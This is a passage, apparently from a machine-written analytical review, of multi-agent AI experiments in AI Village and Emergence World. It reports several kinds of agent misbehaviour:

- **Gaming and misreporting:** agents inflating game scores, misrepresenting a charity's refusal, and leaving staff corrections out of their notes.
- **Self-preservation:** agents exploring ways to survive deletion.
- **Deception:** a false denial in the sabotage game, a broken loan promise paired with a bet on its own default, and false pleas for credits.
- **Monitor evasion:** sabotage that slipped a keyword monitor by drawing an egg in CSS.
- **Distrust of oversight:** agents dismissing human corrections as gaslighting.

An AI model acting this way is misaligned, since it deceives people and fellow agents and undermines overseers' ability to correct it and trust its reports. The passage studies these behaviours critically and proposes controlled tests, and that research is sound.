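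The agents first tried to fix these habits themselves in the autumn of 2025, when their goal for a week was to give each other therapy. They wrote a "Mutual-Aid Playbook" and coached each other out of repetitive loops. AI Digest credits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to keep posting the same message, with more than 175 minutes of productive silence. The improvement didn't last, and within about two months Gemini 2.5 Pro was leading the week of debugging that produced the list of 26 bugs.

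Gemini had earlier blamed bugs, but by June 2026 it was blaming an enemy. In its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", it claimed to have proof that an intelligent adversary was working through the system. During a week when it was supposed to be playing a text adventure game, it reported hostile attacks on its environment 58 times.

### The June 2026 session

On 22 June, a staff member gave every other agent the goal of helping Gemini 2.5 Pro and let them operate its computer remotely. Fifteen agents joined in. Gemini first asked for help getting around a "network blockade". It had just searched for software to control its firewall, and the search had worked normally. Gemini took even this as evidence of a blockade, concluding that an adversary was filtering by keyword and had missed this search.

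The agents tried several approaches, which AI Village describes message by message. Claude Haiku 4.5 spoke like a therapist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini that it was imagining the threat, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that they were ganging up on Gemini and proposed that everyone wait for it to reply.

Gemini seems to have changed its mind because it tested its theory. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.8 and others asked it to try fetching a web page and simulating a software installation before it changed the firewall. AI Digest reports that, meanwhile, GPT-5.4 found that the supposedly blocked download page loaded fine, and Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections on Gemini's screen were normal firewall behaviour. Both of Gemini's tests succeeded, and it announced that it was "formally retracting" its theory. AI Village puts the recovery at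 nine minutes, but AI Digest's log places the tests about an hour after the opening message, so the nine minutes may cover only the main conversation.

The agents were worse at sharing a terminal. When Gemini went on to install some software, several agents typed into its terminal at once, and "mkdir", the command to make a folder, came out as "2kdir". Claude Opus 4.7 eventually asked all but one agent to stop typing.

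Gemini's notes contained the full correction at the end of the day and still did a week later. Gemini started accepting the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them. It now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. In November, AI Digest judged that the retraction "didn't hold for long". Gemini still blamed its tools before checking, but backed down when someone showed it the logs.

The session went much faster than the search for the contact list, probably in part because the models were better. The belief in this session was also easier to test. Loading one page is enough to show that the network isn't completely blocked, but after every failed search for a missing file, the file could still be somewhere else. A colleague may help an agent with a false belief more by suggesting the right test than by arguing with it.

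The staff member had told the fifteen helpers that Gemini was struggling and had asked them to stick to what they thought was "logical and real". None of them seems to have adopted Gemini's theory. This suggests that newer models are harder to persuade than the Claude agents of 2025, but the session can't show how the helpers would have reacted without the warning.

Gemini's trouble still affected the group in November 2026, when the agents were building their census of AI agents. According to its notes, four of its proposed changes to the shared code failed in a row and blocked the team, until the project's leaders had another agent, Gemini 4 Argon, review its work. It also approved a change after checking only three of the 12 items in it, and treated a publishing order meant for someone else as its own. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop, and it kept promising to. The other agents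 lost time, but nothing in AI Digest's account suggests they began to doubt their own computers.

### When agents reject a correction

People can correct an agent's false belief only if the agent trusts them. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents decided that the people were gaslighting them. The agents had logs to support their position, but the logs recorded only their search for the document and their discussions of whether it was real.

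The agents' records then made matters worse. The copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that runs in Claude Code wrote a history of the Village in which it called the incident "a formative moment". It wrote that the agents had learned that those in authority could deny their shared reality, and had chosen to trust their "collective experience over official pronouncements". In the search for the contact list, the agents had ignored people for days but eventually listened. A later agent that read the Village history would find a reason to distrust the next correction as well.

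An agent can also accept a correction but leave it out of its notes. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro wanted a human volunteer to reproduce some bugs. A staff member had told the agents that the bugs were their own mistakes, and this turned out to be right, though Gemini 3 Pro had doubted it. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its notes that it had debunked the bugs through its own testing. The notes didn't mention the staff member, so Gemini 3 Pro had no record that staff had been right.

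The late-2026 reports suggest that newer agents can still be stubborn about their own past but give way to evidence they can inspect. Fable 5 flatly denied having posted in a separate public chat until its browser history proved that it had. Fable 5.1 made the opposite mistake with its paper on AI safety. When staff told it that a preprint server accepted papers only from human submitters, it dropped its plan to submit there, and it later decided that it had accepted what they said "too completely".

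## What happens when agents' interests conflict?

The agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list were mistaken, but they were all working toward the same outcome. Agents share an aim in most Village goals, so these goals provide little evidence about whether agents would cooperate against their own interests. AI Digest's timeline and Tekofsky's review of 2025 include only four clear contests among that year's 16 goals: selling merchandise, completing games, debating and playing chess.

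Conflicts between agents and people are easier to find. For example, customers exploited Anthropic's shop from the start. Agents in the towns of Emergence World also stole and made false pleas for credits. The evidence from the Village consists of those contests, a few more in 2026, a sabotage game and one unpaid debt.

### The sabotage game

In March 2026, AI Digest asked 12 agents to build a role-playing video game together while some of them secretly tried to sabotage it. According to Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, every agent privately rolled a die at the start of each day, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for that day. A saboteur had to slip an "easter egg" (any reference to an egg that a person would recognize) into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect, guilty or not, for the rest of that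 day. AI Digest reports that the game lasted nine days and that the die had six sides, which means an average day should have had about two saboteurs.

Most of the agents were bad at getting eggs past their team. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed adding food items with names like "farmFreshOmelet" and "dragonNestSouffle", which other agents spotted almost at once. GPT-5.1 had the cleverer idea of writing the team's procedure for detecting eggs, so that it could more easily get one through later, but it backed out because it might be caught.

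Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an egg into the game undetected, each on its second turn as saboteur. By then the agents were scanning all new code for words related to eggs, and they added new words to the search whenever they caught someone. Opus 4.6's first six eggs had failed almost immediately, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a machine-written profile. On its second turn, it drew an egg using CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks, so a search for words couldn't find it.

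Tekofsky concludes that both agents learned from their own failures and from other agents' attempts. This is convincing for Opus 4.6, which found a way round a defence it had seen in use. It's less clear what Sonnet 4.5 learned, because it seems to have spent its first turn refusing to play. The results also don't show which models are better at deception. Tekofsky names four other agents that got caught but doesn't give the number of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 never rolled a 1, which had about a 19 percent chance of happening to any given agent over nine days.

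The refusals were more surprising than the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rolled a 1 but refused to sabotage anything because the other agents might vote it out, which would stop it from working on the game. It described this as an ethical decision. Sonnet 4.5 also refused the next day. When both later rolled a 1 again, they agreed to sabotage without hesitation.

AI Digest assigned the roles, so a saboteur that hid an egg was following its instructions. A saboteur that refused was disobeying them so that it could keep working on another task it had been given. It would therefore be a mistake to count eggs as betrayal or refusals as cooperation. The game tested how well agents deceive and detect each other, but it can't show whether an agent would turn on its colleagues for its own gain.

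### False accusations and a false denial

The agents were also bad at judging who was guilty. On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 decided that the spacing in GPT-5's badly indented script was a code. Kozobarich reports that it assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spaces, got EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and treated this as a possible hidden signature. The other agents all voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologized, although it was never a saboteur during the game.

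The supposed code was worthless as evidence. A random string of 14 letters, each equally likely to be E or G, contains "EGG" about 90 percent of the time. Once DeepSeek had chosen those two letters, it would probably have found the word in almost any untidy script. None of the other agents seems to have tried the same method on an innocent colleague's script. Doing so would have exposed the problem in a minute or two.

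The agents also voted against the copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that runs in Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, a staff member confirmed that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided that their vote should stand, and one wrote in its notes that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The vote should have lapsed overnight under the rules, but the note could still count against Claude Code later.

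The agents made the opposite mistake with Sonnet 4.5. In a routine progress update, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. When Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet 4.5 denied revealing anything. Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 replied that the others were confusing its private notes with the public chat: "Internal memory ≠ chat messages." Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologized for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich writes that by the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

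It is unclear from this account whether Sonnet 4.5 was lying or had lost track of what it had posted. It had a motive to lie, but Village agents also misremember their messages when they have nothing to gain. The effect on the others was the same either way, and the agents could have settled the dispute by checking what was posted in the chat at the time Opus 4.6 gave.

In these two cases, the accused agent's manner may have mattered more than the evidence. GPT-5 was innocent but apologetic, and it lost a unanimous vote. Sonnet 4.5 had confessed in writing, but it got its accuser to back down by firmly denying the accusation. Two cases are too few to establish this, but a short sandbox experiment could easily test it. Every run would give the group the same accurate logs and vary only whether the accused agent apologizes or denies everything.

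### Rivals that help each other

In summer 2025, four agents ran rival merchandise stores in the Village's first real contest. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that the agents still gave each other technical fixes, wrote troubleshooting guides and set up shared folders. About a week in, a staff member had to clarify that they were competing individually.

Their advertising became more competitive after that. Claude Opus 4 published more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post without an account. One promised a "mystery discount", which it said was giving customers 38.5 percent off. OpenAI's o3 went through its rival's checkout and published an article titled "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount." Opus 4 then said o3's article was part of the mystery. So o3 had a reason to check a rival's claim, and it did so properly. Only weeks earlier, it had persuaded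 the same colleagues to search for a contact list that didn't exist.

A staff member looked at the agents' accounts and announced the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

These figures correct the claim in the machine-written summary of the contest that Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product. They also show how little the agents knew about their own positions. o3 thought it had no orders, and Opus 4 had been misreading its order page. An agent that doesn't know its own score can hardly work out how much helping a rival will hurt its chances. The agents cooperated by sharing fixes, but they may simply have been continuing a habit from earlier goals.

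The same question arises with the gaming contest, which seven agents played from 18 to 22 August (AI Digest, *Complete as many games as you can in a week!*, 2025). Agents told their rivals which games they were beating, and rivals that copied them scored higher. An agent trying to win should have kept its best game secret.

In AI Digest's rerun without the shared chat, agents stuck with their first game, so the switching in the original run probably depended on hearing from rivals. Without the rerun, it would be equally plausible that the agents ended up playing the same games because similar models each tried several and independently settled on the easiest. In that case, the agents in the rerun would also have moved on to easier games. The rerun is valuable because almost nothing else in the Village has a comparison.

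The rerun is much less informative about scores. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, reports that the agents won no games in the original contest, but AI Digest's summary says Claude Opus 4.1 finished a game of Mahjongg Solitaire, and Tekofsky credits Opus 4 with the only "skillful" win. If the seven agents won nothing, the copiers' higher totals must measure partial progress. Tekofsky also doesn't report how many times AI Digest repeated the goal or which models it used.

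The rerun also can't explain why the agents shared their discoveries. They may have wanted to help, or they may have been reporting their progress out of habit, as they did in other weeks. To test this, AI Digest could keep the chat open and remind half the agents, just before each post, that rivals will read it and may overtake them. If the agents had only been reporting out of habit, those reminded should share less.

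According to AI Digest, the organizers of a later hacking contest told the agents not to post solutions in the chat or in the summaries of their computer sessions, and banned them from watching each other's screens on the Village website. These rules make the contest fairer, but if the agents kept their solutions to themselves, we can't tell whether they would have done so without the rules.

### Winning with an outside program

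AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* describes a tournament the agents held in December 2025 on Lichess, a free chess site. It began with another case of an agent helping a rival. DeepSeek-V3.2 could use only text and couldn't operate the website, so Gemini 2.5 Pro created an account for it and generated an access token, a password for software. The token didn't work, and a staff member eventually supplied one that did.

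For the first few days of the tournament, the agents mostly struggled to move a piece at all. GPT-5 never managed to log in. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make any moves through the website in 28 consecutive sessions, then succeeded immediately when it sent its moves to Lichess as code. Nearly every other agent switched to this method within hours. DeepSeek wrote a program that checked its games every 30 seconds and played automatically.

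DeepSeek won the tournament with the help of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Tekofsky reports that the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish choose their moves. The Village team says only the Claude agents refused to use it.

Whether this was cheating depends on what the agents thought the contest was about. Lichess bans computer assistance, but a staff member had told the agents they could play there if they played only each other. An agent could have taken this to mean that any software was acceptable. Tekofsky lists the episode among those where oversight proved necessary, so AI Digest evidently expected the agents to choose their own moves. Agents that did so gave up an easy advantage over their rivals, which is better evidence of restraint than anything in the sabotage game.

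Agents competed more openly in the contests of 2026. In late February, they had to propose challenges that they expected to win. AI Digest's *Challenge each other* describes agents preparing solutions in advance, and Opus 4.6 wrote scripts that submitted its entry seconds after a challenge opened. The wording of the goal invited this behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't show that newer models are less generous to rivals. The Village team says that agents in 2026 sometimes agreed to collaborate during contests and sometimes competed in earnest, and it doesn't yet know why.

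### The loan that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't repay

Opus 4.6's unpaid loan is the Village's clearest case of an agent breaking a promise in favour of its own goal. From July 2026, its goal was to make as much mana as possible on the prediction market Manifold. Opus 4.6 started with 500 mana and accepted a loan of 5,000 from another user, which Opus 4.5 had passed on. It bet much of the mana on tennis. floomf2653, who reconstructed the episode, found that Opus 4.6 had imagined two Grand Slam titles for the player it was backing.

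On 5 August, Opus 4.6 wrote "I absolutely intend to repay". Two days later it refused, because repaying "directly contradicts my goal". It also bet that it wouldn't repay, in a market where other users were trading and it controlled the outcome. When AI Digest asked the agents to reflect on their work at the end of the goal period, Opus 4.6 looked up the episode in the Village's history and admitted all of this.

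Opus 4.6 owed about 5,150 mana and apparently could have repaid it. It got back the 1,765 mana it had lost in the break-in of 6 August. One user then sent it 5,000 mana and asked it to use the money for the loan. Dozens more sent 10 mana each, the price of a message on Manifold, mostly to urge repayment. According to a draft post by three of the agents, its balance after these gifts was more than 5,800 mana.

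The conflict between Opus 4.6's promise and its goal can't fully explain its decision not to repay, because the goal hadn't changed. Under the same instruction to maximize mana, it had first meant to repay and had sent its creditor 100 mana as a gesture of good faith. It changed its mind after someone broke into its account and GLM-5.2 warned of a pressure campaign. Opus 4.6 may have used the goal to justify a decision it had already made for other reasons.

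Refusing to repay the loan may not have served the goal. Opus 4.6 could have bet that it would repay and then done so, and floomf2653 notes that many of the later messages suggested ways to profit from repaying. Opus 4.6 ended the period with 44.25 mana in cash and about 45 open bets. It seems more likely to have stopped considering any proposal involving the loan than to have calculated that it should default.

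GPT-5.6 Sol, another agent that traded on Manifold, avoided this problem. It published a ledger of its trades and turned down a loan from a spectator, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. So trying to make money on a prediction market doesn't always lead an agent to borrow what it won't return. But Sol turned down nearly everything other agents and people offered it, so we don't know whether it would have repaid a debt when doing so was inconvenient.

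### Would rewards make the agents behave worse?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together against their operators' wishes. The Village team says its own agents have never resorted to desperate measures on impossible goals. It hypothesizes that they have little reason to break rules when they can't succeed, because nothing in the Village rewards success, AI Digest doesn't select agents by their results, and the agents probably know this.

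The idea is reasonable, but the Village provides only weak support for it. The team's examples of impossible goals are reducing global poverty and reducing global suffering "as much as you can". These are hopeless only if the agent expects to finish, since any small improvement counts as progress and there is always more the agent can do, such as building another website. An unsolvable pass-or-fail task would put an agent under much more pressure.

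"Within bounds" also has to be read fairly narrowly. During the poverty goal, the Claude agents presented Heifer International's refusal as an endorsement. AI Digest reports that in June 2026, while some agents were working on global suffering, others had to complete impressive games and ran millions of rounds of arithmetic to inflate their scores until a staff member stopped them. The hypothesis concerns more serious misconduct than this, but these agents did exaggerate their results and game a measure of success without any reward for doing so.

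The team cites Gemini 2.5 Pro in support. Gemini struggled so much with ordinary tasks that simply running for months may have been an impossible task for it, and it despaired and behaved worse as a result. But Gemini wasn't rewarded for success either, so if it despaired anyway, the absence of rewards can't be what protects the other agents from despair.

It's also uncertain what the agents believe about rewards. Tekofsky found that by late 2025, agents increasingly assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, referred to the date "in this simulation". An agent that thinks it is in training may well think someone is scoring it.

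A proper test would separately vary whether the task can be done and whether success has consequences. The same models would run in the same scaffold on a pass-or-fail task, in a closed environment where rule-breaking can't hurt anyone. Half the groups would get a solvable version of the task and half an unsolvable one. Within each half, the experimenters would tell some agents that their results don't matter and others that only successful agents will keep running. They would decide beforehand what counts as breaking the rules and repeat each combination many times.

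If the Village team is right, violations should be most common among agents that have an impossible task and believe they must succeed. If rewards increase violations just as much on the solvable task, impossibility isn't the cause. If agents behave well in all four conditions, something else may be restraining them, such as the Village's always-on security safeguards or the help-desk address in every agent's prompt.

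Such an experiment would still test only what agents believe about rewards. Developers also reward models during training, and an agent may keep habits it learned then even when it knows that nobody is scoring it. To test this part of the hypothesis, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without rewards for passing unsolvable tasks, then give both copies the same Village goal.

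## What happens when identical societies run on different models?

The Village team suspects that its agents stay within bounds because nothing in the Village rewards success. In Emergence World, by contrast, agents died if they ran out of energy. Akkil and colleagues gave five simulated towns the same roles, rules and resources, ran each of four towns on a different model, and mixed all four models in the fifth. Of these long runs, this one is the closest to a controlled experiment. The single-model towns fared so differently that the model almost certainly matters. The evidence that agents also adapt to their neighbours is much weaker.

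### How agents lived and died

Each town had the same ten characters and more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents constantly lost energy and died if their energy reached zero. To recharge, they had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits. Every few days, agents could present their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, and their neighbours voted on who deserved a grant. An agent could also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal up to ten from an agent standing nearby.

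An agent that gave away a credit had fewer left to keep itself alive, so helping a neighbour this way was cooperation in the strict sense. Making a false plea for credits exploited that cooperation.

Agents could change the rules by voting at the town hall. A proposal passed once 70 percent of all agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal in a full town needed six other supporters. A hidden administrator, also an AI agent, carried out the decision. It could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete a resident, so being voted out was the second way an agent could die. In one case, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Tech Monitor reports that the company called this the first recorded instance of an agent choosing to "self-terminate". But every prompt in this game mentioned dying, so the vote is weak evidence of anything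 like a wish to die.

The prompts also suggested crime. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways an agent could restore its "influence", another of its needs, while noting that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's included "Take what you can". Akkil and colleagues say they provided tools for punching, stealing and arson to create "genuine moral dilemmas". The crime counts therefore measure how each model responded to these prompts and tools, and a model might behave quite differently in a town whose prompts never suggested crime.

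The towns' prompts also differed in one line, which told each agent what model powered its "brain" and could easily have been left out. A model told that it is Grok may act on what it has learned about Grok's reputation. The effect is probably small, but El Kandoussi's group chats showed that real model names can change how agents behave.

### Five towns, five outcomes

The crime totals below come from a company post by Akkil and colleagues and cover successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The last column gives the false statements that the researchers confirmed by checking the towns' records.

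| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 55% | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within about four days | 183 | 55–85% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 | 0 |

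The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In the Gemini town, crime kept rising until the end of the run. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them, and they did too little to keep themselves alive.

Towns with more crime didn't consistently have more deaths. Gemini's town had the most crime but no deaths, and every agent in GPT-5-mini's town died despite almost no crime. Violence may therefore not be why the Grok agents died out. It could have contributed, since a robbed agent might be unable to pay for a recharge, and a burning building kept everyone out for four hours. But one Grok agent told its neighbours that it was dying with no energy while it held about 15 credits, enough for a recharge, and it never recharged. The researchers ran a "non-reasoning" version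 of Grok, which answers without working through a problem first, and this may have made such failures more likely.

A low crime count can also be a sign of inactivity. In GPT-5-mini's town, only 23.5 percent of the buildings were visited by at least three agents, compared with 88.2 percent in Claude's town. Claude's agents therefore had plenty of opportunities for crime and didn't take them.

### Was the Claude town the safest?

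Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, accurately described the Claude town as a largely stable democracy with no crime. But agents could also harm their neighbours without committing crimes, and stability can hide a lack of real debate.

Akkil and colleagues regard 98 percent approval as a sign of rubber-stamping. The agents had instructions to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. However, the figure may exaggerate how much they agreed. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal. Since a proposal passed automatically with six votes besides the proposer's, voting on most proposals probably ended before the last three agents had taken part. Opponents also had little reason to go to the town hall, because a missing vote counted against a proposal just as much as a "no". The 98 percent therefore mostly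 describes the agents that turned up first. Still, seven of the ten supported nearly everything, even though the town's conflict mediator had instructions to prevent that much agreement.

The more serious problem was that Claude agents lied about their credits. They broadcast messages saying that they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the town's ledger showed that they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false pleas, more than in any other town.

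To find cases of deception, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions that the agents took across the five towns. It flagged 81. The researchers then checked each flag against the ledger and the records of votes, proposals and other actions, and confirmed only 39. Fourteen were not deception, and 17 concerned claims that no record could settle, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. The remaining 11 came from two experiments that Claude agents had announced, in which they spread false claims to see how the town would react. Akkil and colleagues left these out of the total, which is reasonable as long as the neighbours knew about the experiments.

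The audit changed the comparison between towns. The classifier had flagged 29 actions in the Claude town and 28 in the mixed town, but the audit confirmed only 12 of the 28. One common error was to treat a true accusation as a lie, so relying on the raw flags would have penalized agents for reporting crimes. In the Gemini town, for example, an agent complained that a neighbour had stolen five credits and set a fire. The classifier labelled the complaint fabricated, although the ledger and the action log supported it.

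The same problem arose with corruption, because the Grok town looks thoroughly corrupt or almost clean depending on whether one counts offers or completed deals. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns, only two completed vote deals and no completed bribes could be confirmed from the records. In one deal, two Grok agents voted for each other's proposals as promised. In the other, in the mixed town, the recipient returned the payment and announced that "the Signal is not for sale".

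The Claude town's lead in deception also depends on how one counts. Its ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, so its 18 false pleas come to 0.12 per agent-day. Grok's town had four confirmed deceptions in the roughly 40 agent-days before it died out, a similar rate of about 0.10. Gemini's town lasted as long as Claude's and had five confirmed deceptions, so the gap between those two remains. But a message to five neighbours counts as five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes, so one agent that begged repeatedly could account for much of the total.

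It also isn't clear that every confirmed deception was a lie, because the ledger can show that a statement was false but not that the agent knew it. Each prompt gave the agent's current balance, so an agent that claimed to have nothing should have known that was false. But the Grok agent that begged while holding 15 credits, which it never spent, seems more confused than deceptive. In the mixed town, the auditors counted a claim about a nonexistent agent called Lux as misinformation, yet the town hall had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented. If the claim came after that, the agent may have believed the official record.

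The audit also checked only the statements that the classifier had flagged. The classifier read at most 300 characters of each action's details, and when a request to it failed, the software recorded the whole batch of 50 actions as innocent. The classifier belongs to the same family as the model in the Gemini town, which might make it more lenient there. To find false pleas without the classifier, the researchers could search for every message that mentions a balance and compare that balance with the ledger.

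In the Claude town, agents never committed punching, theft or arson, which the prompts clearly marked as crimes. Deception was less clearly prohibited. Akkil and colleagues list it among the prohibited acts, but the prompts they reproduce don't explicitly ban lying, and elsewhere they say deception breaks no explicit rule. Claude agents may have been much better at following stated rules than at being honest without one. A good test would be to add a sentence to the prompt that bans false statements about one's balance.

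### Did agents adapt to their neighbours?

The mixed town had three agents on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Akkil and colleagues argue that these agents took on some of their neighbours' norms, which they call normative drift. As their main evidence, they compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own town with the share in the mixed one.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Individual agents in the mixed town |
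|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | Flora 7.8%, Mira 3.1%, Anchor 0.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | Blackbox 1.4%, Anvil 0.2%, Genome 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | Horizon 2.0%, Spark 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | Kade 0.07%, Lovely 0% |

The researchers attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" around it, but describe a "high-violation majority" when discussing the two Claude agents in the same town. The first description fits the data better, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the other eight agents committed 21 in total.

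The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, far fewer than the roughly 105 they would have committed at the Grok town's rate of 4.6 percent. Early deaths can't explain the difference, because these agents had more time to misbehave than those in the Grok town. They took about 760 actions each, while the Grok town's agents took about 400 each before dying, if the 4.6 percent rate is based on that town's 183 crimes.

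But the two rates don't cover the same characters. Grok played all ten roles in its own town, but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were at the centre of the Grok town's first fights, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues say that violations follow the model and not the role, because the risk researcher Kade had a rate of 3.6 percent on Grok and 0.07 percent on Claude. This shows that the model matters for Kade, but not that roles have no effect. In the mixed town, three agents on the same Gemini model ranged from 0.6 to 7.8 percent, a far bigger difference than between Gemini's two towns. Anyone with the released logs could make a fairer comparison by using only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, the three characters Grok played in both towns.

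Even if their neighbours did restrain the Grok agents, the agents may not have adopted new norms. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor immediately punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened and robbed Anchor, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. When everyone retaliates, one punch can lead to many more. An agent that is just as willing to fight gets into fewer fights among less aggressive neighbours, because fewer of them hit back.

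The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad behavior from their peers comes from a single quarrel. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These three acts were the only violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues suggest in their company post that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade targeted only the agent that had burned down its home. Nobody burned homes in the Claude town, so its agents never had the same reason to retaliate.

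Researchers could distinguish imitation from retaliation by placing a Claude agent among thieves and arsonists who never target it. The agent should start robbing bystanders if it has learned from them that stealing is acceptable, but remain peaceful if it only retaliates when attacked.

Claude agents committed none of the confirmed deceptions in the mixed town, compared with 18 in the Claude town. This might suggest the opposite, that mixed company made Claude more honest, but it could easily be chance. If each of the Claude town's roughly six episodes of deception was equally likely to come from any of its ten agents, a given pair of agents would have committed none about a quarter of the time.

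The smaller changes in the table are even less informative, because the counts are uncertain. The table's rates are based on 237 violations in the mixed town, but the company post lists 352 crimes there. The paper also gives two totals for Flora's arson attacks, 28 and 56. If the researchers used the method that gives higher counts for the single-model towns, that could explain all of Gemini's fall from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, but not Grok's tenfold fall.

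Akkil and colleagues also note that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which they think might reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation, given in their company post, is that seven of the agents died.

### How far do the results generalize?

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that its general character was consistent across runs, but they report figures from only one run per town. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and ranking the models would require full results from the repeated runs. Still, if Claude's town was peaceful every time and Grok's collapsed every time, luck in a single run can't explain the difference.

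The choice of models limits what we can conclude from the difference about the companies that made them. Akkil and colleagues mostly used cheaper models because the runs were long. But Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, while the names "Flash" and "mini" mark smaller, faster models. Some of the Claude town's success could therefore be due to greater capability instead of better values. To stay alive, an agent had to keep track of several needs at once, find the right location for each tool and earn credits in time. A town running on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, would help separate the two explanations. If its agents died as quickly as GPT-5-mini's but still committed no crimes, capability would explain the Sonnet town's survival but not its lack of crime.

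The researchers also have an interest in the result. According to Tech Monitor, Emergence builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. The company argues that the towns show a need for formally verified safety systems, which would use mathematical proof to guarantee that an agent can't take certain actions. The study didn't compare towns with and without such systems, though they may well be a good idea. In all five towns, agents could commit arson because the designers had given them a tool for it.

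The company's claim that creative models may be predisposed to instability is weaker still. It rests mainly on Gemini's town, which had the most crime and what the company considered the richest social output, but one town can't establish a trade-off between creativity and stability. Gemini's agents published 281 public posts, only slightly more than the 249 in Claude's peaceful town and fewer than the 360 in the mixed town, though the number of posts doesn't measure creativity.

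In September 2026, Emergence announced a second study, with seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days and included staged shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation. 杨 reports in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that in one scenario the agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that people might end the experiment, they also explored ways to survive deletion. The staged shocks are an improvement because researchers can compare behaviour before and after a known event. But 杨 doesn't identify which models did these things or how many of the seven worlds were involved, so the second study can't yet strengthen the comparison between models.

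### Societies with successors

None of the five towns ever gained a resident, though the survivors in the mixed town tried to add one. They passed the proposal to create Lux, agreed on a welcome protocol, and published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything. One of the Claude agents, Lovely, also used 47 bricks to build a monument to the dead, and wrote a statistical article that cited earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade. Akkil and colleagues present this as a self-organized research programme. It was partly a result of the prompts, which described science as the town's "richest calling" and made Lovely the city's "memory and conscience".

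*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, studies agents that live on a two-dimensional grid, where they gather and exchange energy, talk and reproduce. Each agent has a limited lifespan, but its successors can keep the society going after all the original members have died. For this kind of run, generations are a more useful measure of length than days.

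The agents can also write artifacts, which are texts that stay on the grid after their makers die. Later agents can read, change and build on them. The models' parameters don't change, so a generation can pass on what it learns only through artifacts or conversation. One agent, running on GPT-5.1, observed that artifacts preserve what the grid otherwise loses. Artifacts are a little like the Village's memory files, except that other agents inherit them.

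*TerraLingua*'s main finding is that lasting artifacts support more complex behaviour and culture. The paper reports cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government, and families of artifacts that branch as agents modify earlier ones. The grid initially contained only basic resources and agents, whereas Akkil and colleagues supplied a constitution, a town hall and ten roles. *TerraLingua* is therefore better evidence that agents can create institutions for themselves, though, as in Project Sid, the models had already learned from their training data what laws and records are. Emergence World is more informative about differences between models.

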